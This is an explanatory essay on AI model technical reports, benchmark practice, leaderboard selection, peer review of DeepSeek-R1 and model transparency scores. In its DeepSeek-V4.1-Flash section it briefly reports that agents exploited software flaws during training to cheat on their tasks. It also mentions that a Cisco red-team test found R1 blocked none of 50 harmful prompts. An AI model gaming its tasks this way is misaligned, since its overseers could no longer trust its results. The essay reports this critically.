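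The July report includes substantive engineering detail. Google trained the models on several pods, each with 8,960 of its TPUv5p chips, in more than one data centre. Hardware failures interrupted training several times an hour. After a failure, the new system lost tens of seconds and then continued with fewer chips, whereas earlier systems had waited ten minutes or more for healthy machines.

Google also looked for chips that produced wrong results without reporting an error. Its software repeated any suspicious training step, about 0.25% of all steps, and compared the outcomes. 6% of those repeats revealed a real hardware fault, or roughly one training step in 6,700. The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing.

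Other engineers can learn from these details, but they cannot determine the model's size or cost from them. Google did not give the number of parameters, the number of pods, the length of the run or the total compute, so a reader who knows that the chips were busy 93.4% of the time still cannot calculate how much computing they did. Google also described the data only in general terms. The main training used public web documents, code, images, audio and video. Later training used example instructions with responses, people's preferences between answers, and records of tool use.

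The benchmark scores are easier to check than those of 2023. Unless stated otherwise, Google allowed one attempt per question with no voting. It used the public API with default settings and listed the exact name of each model version, so an outsider could run the same version. Most of the rival models' scores were those reported by their developers, and Google warned that the scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, were not directly comparable.

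Some of the prose still reads like an advertisement. Google wrote that the models' results on factual benchmarks were "cementing Gemini as the model of choice for information-seeking demands". On one of those benchmarks, a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score in Google's table but answered only 54.0% of the questions correctly.

### LMArena and private testing

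The first chart in the report plots each model's price against its score on LMArena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into a score for each model. Ignoring ties, a model that is *d* points ahead of another should win this share of their contests:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was 122 Elo points ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Under the Elo formula, voters would prefer the newer model about 67% of the time.

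Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many unreleased models on the site and published only the score of the one they chose. They counted 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google in tests between January and March 2025, and nearly all of Google's were versions of Gemini. Publishing only the highest of many scores can inflate the result, because each score is partly luck and the highest is likely to be a lucky one.

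*The Leaderboard Illusion* has 13 authors, eight of whom worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, and the NeurIPS conference later accepted the paper after peer review.

The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it and gave inconsistent figures, about 100 points from testing 10 models in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. They also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

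LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 models after 3,000 votes would add about 11 points, which under the formula means 52% of votes instead of 50%, and said that even this gain disappears as new votes come in after release. LMArena also correctly noted that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, but a company that picks the highest score benefits from chance differences.

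LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and any developer could submit as many models as capacity allowed. Private testing was common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models. LMArena promised to label scores "provisional" until they had 2,000 new votes, but only for companies that had tested more than 10 models in parallel, so Google, with 10, would not have received the label.

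The programmer Simon Willison thought LMArena's first response avoided the main issue, which was that companies could withdraw models without anyone seeing their scores. Those scores would help outsiders judge how good a company is at building models.

Access to Arena data may matter more than luck, because a company can use the data to learn what voters like. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data. When they trained a model with 70% Arena data instead of none, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that the benchmark uses an AI judge, not human votes.

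Lucky selection alone is unlikely to explain a gain as large as Gemini's 122 points, especially since Google took the scores from the site in June, when the model had been public for months. The gain is good evidence that voters preferred the new model's answers, but weaker evidence that the answers were more accurate, because voters may reward style.

### Which benchmarks companies choose

A company can also make its models look better by choosing which results to report. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks in announcements of 139 models released in 2025. The models came from 11 developers, including Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and one nonprofit, the Allen Institute for AI. Of the 231 benchmarks mentioned, 63.2% were each used by a single developer. MMLU, the benchmark at the centre of the 2023 dispute,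 ranked only 35th among those used for closed models.

The 63.2% is a share of distinct benchmarks, so each one counts once, however often developers cited it. The most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in nearly half the announcements that cited any benchmark. Some of the rare benchmarks may also be specialised tests for image or video models. Even so, Baack and colleagues found that developers often described the same test differently. Only 53.7% of the announcements that cited LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, presented it as a test of coding.

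The study covers launch announcements and leaves out arXiv papers and model cards, but the Gemini 2.5 report can be checked in a similar way. Its main comparison with rivals uses 11 benchmarks. Eight are among the 15 most popular in the study, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on four of them. Google researchers created the other three, and Gemini came first on all three. Google may simply have built tests for abilities it had worked hard on, such as reading very long documents. The eight popular benchmarks are still a better basis for comparing companies, and Google deserves credit for publishing the four results where Gemini did not come first.

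### Where the later documents are

Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro on its website in November 2025, along with a separate report on tests for dangerous capabilities. The card describes the architecture and training data in general terms and does not give the number of parameters. Google has also published its Gemini 4 documents on its website. It does not appear to have posted a technical report on Gemini 3 or Gemini 4 to arXiv.

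## DeepSeek's reports and what outside checking adds

DeepSeek launched its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025, and posted the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* on arXiv two days later. R1 is an open-weight model, so outsiders could repeat DeepSeek's tests on the same model. DeepSeek also submitted the paper to *Nature*, which published a revised version that September. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* called this "a rarity for an AI company".

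GPT-3's paper passed peer review at NeurIPS in 2020, although news reports often described R1 as the first major language model to do so. More unusually, *Nature* published the reviewers' comments on R1 and DeepSeek's replies, so readers can see what the review changed.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started with V3-Base, a model it had already trained to predict text. It first made an experimental version called R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours the ones that earn a reward:

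1. The model writes 16 answers to the same problem, each with its reasoning.
2. A program rewards each answer that is correct, and adds a reward for using the required format.
3. Training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on the answer's "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Ignoring the format reward, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point each, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

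The method does not grade the reasoning itself, so it needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a single final answer or code that has to pass tests. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and a vote among several answers raised it to 86.7%.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples. It then alternated reinforcement learning with training on about 800,000 more examples, most of them reasoning that an earlier version of the model had written.

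The preprint described the method well enough for others to try it. Within days, a group led by Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, used the same approach to train a small model to solve number puzzles for about $30. Their result supported the method but did not verify R1's scores.

### What the reviewers changed

Eight reviewers examined the paper for *Nature*. They asked for more information about the training data, contamination and safety, and asked whether R1 had learned from other companies' models. They also objected to language that made the model sound human, and GMT8 Press (2025) noted that the published version has less of it.

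The published version also gave R1's training cost for the first time, in its supplement:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Producing training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The figures agree. According to Particle.news' *Nature Publishes DeepSeek R1 Paper, Detailing $294,000 Training and H800 Cluster*, the final run took 80 hours on 512 chips, or 40,960 chip-hours. Building R1 from scratch would cost more than $294,000, which leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and about $6 million for the base model.

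DeepSeek added a breakdown of the problems it had used for reinforcement learning, including 26,000 in mathematics and 17,000 in programming. It published samples but not the full set.

To limit contamination, DeepSeek said it removed training text that shared a run of ten words with a test question or its solution, including about six million texts in mathematics alone. It admitted that the filter could miss paraphrased questions, a weakness critics also found in OpenAI's check for GPT-4. Stronger evidence against contamination came from testing R1 on questions written after its release. R1 scored 75% on AIME 2025, compared with 79.8% on AIME 2024, so memorised questions cannot explain much of the 2024 score.

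The reviewers could not fully settle whether R1 had learned from OpenAI's models, as OpenAI suspected. DeepSeek replied that it had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from those models. It said its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Only a search of the training data could confirm DeepSeek's account. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer who works at the AI platform Hugging Face, told *Nature* that he could not be completely sure, but he thought other groups' replications showed that DeepSeek had probably not needed OpenAI's outputs.

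DeepSeek also added a safety evaluation, in which it compared R1 with rival models and rated the model's built-in safety as moderate. Researchers at the network company Cisco had already tried 50 harmful prompts on R1 in January 2025, and it blocked none of them.

Some critics thought the review did not go far enough. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, a post on a Springer Nature forum, still objects to contamination, limited safety testing and the review process itself, and calls for independent audits. The complaint about contamination is fair, because outsiders still could not search R1's training data after five months of review.

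### Whether other companies should submit

*Nature*'s editors used the occasion to invite other companies to submit their models for peer review, in an editorial titled *Bring us your LLMs* (2025). They argued that information flows one way in a technical report, whereas in peer review, reviewers can ask questions and an editor can insist on answers. Reviewers can also object to the benchmarks a company has chosen. The editors said companies could take part without giving up their secrets, as long as they were willing to support their claims with evidence. As an example, they cited a 2023 *Nature* paper on Med-PaLM, Google's closed medical model.

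The obvious objection to peer review is that it can come too late to help people choose a model. DeepSeek submitted the R1 paper in mid-February, and *Nature* accepted it in mid-July and published it in mid-September. By then DeepSeek had released an updated R1 in May and a successor, V3.1, in August. Similarly, Google announced Med-PaLM 2 four months before the peer-reviewed paper on the original Med-PaLM came out.

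Peer review need not delay a product, because a company can launch first and submit the paper later, as DeepSeek did. The reviewed paper is still useful after the model is obsolete, because companies reuse their methods.

Confidentiality is a harder problem, because people qualified to review a frontier model often work for a competitor or may soon. DeepSeek risked little because it had already published the model's parameters and most of its method. A company that keeps its parameters secret could still let reviewers test the model, but they could not check a claim about training data.

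### Two reviewed papers without code

*Nature* has also published company papers that outsiders could not reproduce. In January 2020 McKinney and colleagues, mostly at Google, reported in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* that their system read mammograms more accurately than radiologists had. In the American data, its rate of false alarms was 5.7 percentage points lower than the radiologists', and its rate of missed cancers was 9.4 points lower. Google did not release the code or the trained model.

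Benjamin Haibe-Kains, a cancer researcher in Toronto, and colleagues replied in *Nature* that October with *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*. They listed training settings that the paper had left out and argued that a description in words could not replace the code. They wrote that patient privacy might justify withholding the scans but did not stop Google from releasing software. Haibe-Kains told MIT Technology Review that the study was "more an advertisement for cool technology" than science. Critics make the same complaint about technical reports, but this paper had passed review at one of the world's leading journals.

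McKinney and colleagues answered that much of the code depended on Google's internal tools and would be of little use elsewhere. They pointed out that researchers could apply for access to the British scans, and they worried about releasing what might count as a medical device without a regulator's oversight. They also published an addendum with many of the missing settings, which the reviewers could have asked for before publication.

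The dispute over AlphaFold 3 was larger and ended better. The model, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 with a detailed outline of the algorithm instead of working code, although its policy normally requires authors to share code. Scientists could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website that limited daily predictions and excluded most drug-like molecules. Roland Dunbrack, one of the paper's reviewers, had asked for the code but not received it. He helped write an open letter of protest that more than 1,000 people signed.

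*Nature*'s editors defended the exception, partly because private companies fund so much research that strict rules would keep some of it out of journals. Within days of publication, DeepMind promised to release the code within six months. It released the code that November for non-commercial use and offered academics the trained parameters on request. By then, other groups had begun releasing their own versions, based partly on the published description.

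Access to AlphaFold 3 let researchers run tests that the paper's reviewers could not have run. In 2025, Škrinjar and colleagues tested it and several similar models on about 2,600 structures published after the models' training cutoff. Accuracy fell sharply for structures unlike those in the training data. The peer-reviewed AlphaFold 3 paper gave much less warning of this drop, which matters to drug researchers because they often care most about unfamiliar molecules.

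### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from September 2026, describes a cheap open-weight model for long tasks such as programming. It covers some of the six parts of a full technical report in great detail and others hardly at all:

| Part | What DeepSeek gave | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Number of layers, 552 billion main parameters, 196 billion more in a separate memory | Little of importance |
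| Data | 45 trillion tokens, seven text tokens for each multimodal one, filtering steps | A full list of sources, a contamination check |
| Compute | Nothing directly | Number of chips, running time, cost |
| Training method | Stages, learning rates, batch size | The names of more than 40 "teacher" models |
| Benchmark scores | Settings, and results with different testing software | Where rivals' scores came from |
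| Safety tests | Nothing | Any test for harmful answers |

Readers can estimate the missing compute figure as 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters used for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. V4.1-Flash uses about 16 billion parameters per token when all its layers run, and it was trained on 45 trillion tokens. Its main training run therefore took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 14 times as many as GPT-3's.

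DeepSeek's report on V4.1-Flash lacks a safety evaluation and a contamination check, both of which reviewers had made DeepSeek add to the R1 paper. The missing safety evaluation is more serious, because DeepSeek also reported that the model set a record among open models on cybersecurity tasks. DeepSeek did describe how its agents exploited software flaws during training to cheat on their tasks. Its wording suggests that it made the teacher models, whose answers V4.1-Flash learned to imitate, but a reviewer would probably have asked who made them.

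DeepSeek's summary of the results is too generous. It claimed that V4.1-Flash had matched the best closed models on "the vast majority of benchmarks". The main results table compares it with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or both on 17 benchmarks, and V4.1-Flash has the best score on only six. DeepSeek also wrote that the model "closely approaches" the stronger Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but neither is in the table. It reported no test to support its claim that the model can complete "over 95% of real-world tasks". Near the end, DeepSeek conceded that similar benchmark scores do not mean the model equals the best closed systems on difficult work.

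### Early outside tests

Outsiders began publishing results on launch day. Vals AI (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)*, both from companies that test AI models, include three benchmarks that DeepSeek also used. Two of these are Terminal-Bench, in which a model carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

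| Benchmark | DeepSeek | Outside test |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 90.6% | 74.5% (Vals AI) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 31.2% | 27% (Artificial Analysis) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 36.8% (39.1% on text-only questions) | 39% (Artificial Analysis) |

Vals AI ran the model at "high" reasoning effort, one level below the maximum that DeepSeek used. This difference cannot fully explain the 16-point gap between their Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores, because DeepSeek reported 82.4% at a much lower effort setting than either.

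A more likely cause is the harness, the software that passes a model's commands to the computer and returns the results. DeepSeek tried eight harness set-ups and got scores from 84.1% to 90.6%, the highest with its own. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, scores ranged from 65.5% to 74.2%, and DeepSeek claimed a 0.2-point lead over Opus 5.

Outside testers can disagree with each other even more. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, DeepSeek reported 87.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 for an earlier model, V4-Pro. Artificial Analysis measured 78.7% and Vals AI 54.7%, each with a different harness. None of these is the model's true score, so outside results are most useful for ranking models that the same tester ran in the same way.

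V4.1-Flash did well on that basis. Vals AI ranked it first among open-weight models on its overall index and 15th of all 56 models. It scored only slightly higher than Kimi K3, another open-weight model, but cost $0.30 per test instead of $6.47. 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis also ranked V4.1-Flash above the much larger V4-Pro. Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts ...* (2026) likewise concluded that the early evidence supported good value for money rather than a clear lead in intelligence.

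Few reported scores get even this much checking. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

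Open weights make a model easier to test, but they do not oblige its developer to explain how it was built. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, measures the explaining. They score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth a point each, about how it builds its main model, what the model is like, and how people use it. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), covers 13 companies. Aigazine lists the individual scores, which can be compared with those from 2024:

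| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | not scored | 32 |
| Average of all companies | 58 | 41 |
| Average of the nine companies in both editions | 55 | 49 |

The fall from 58 to 41 exaggerates how much companies changed. The researchers added four companies that all scored below average and dropped several that had scored well. The scores of the nine companies in both editions fell by only six points on average, and part of that drop may be due to new indicators.

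Open-weight developers disclose more on average than closed ones, but two companies account for the difference. The five open-weight developers average 50 points and the eight closed ones 35. IBM scored 95 and AI21 Labs 66, while the other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, average 30, less than the closed companies. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

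The total score is also a poor guide to whether a reader can check a technical report. Google scored nine points higher than DeepSeek, yet Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives Google and OpenAI no points for basic model information, such as size and architecture. How the researchers got their information may also matter. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), Google and OpenAI submitted reports on their own models, while the index team prepared DeepSeek's.

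### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Some claims can be checked even when the company discloses almost nothing about the model. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI probably did not post the whole batch on arXiv, because five days earlier arXiv had introduced a limit of two papers a month per submitter, and the batch would have needed at least 361 submitters.

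The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it under fixed rules. Anyone can run the checker, and the result doesn't depend on whether a professor or a secret model wrote the proof. A person still has to confirm that the statement in the code is the one mathematicians care about, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

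Mathematicians have to read the other manuscripts in the ordinary way. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the company had already withdrawn three, which contained a sign error. People could confirm the error from the text alone, but outsiders could not have checked a benchmark score from the same model because they could not run it.

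The manuscripts are much weaker evidence of how capable the model is. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It made progress on about 9% of them. Outsiders can check the proofs, but they have to trust OpenAI about how many problems the model tried and how much help it had.
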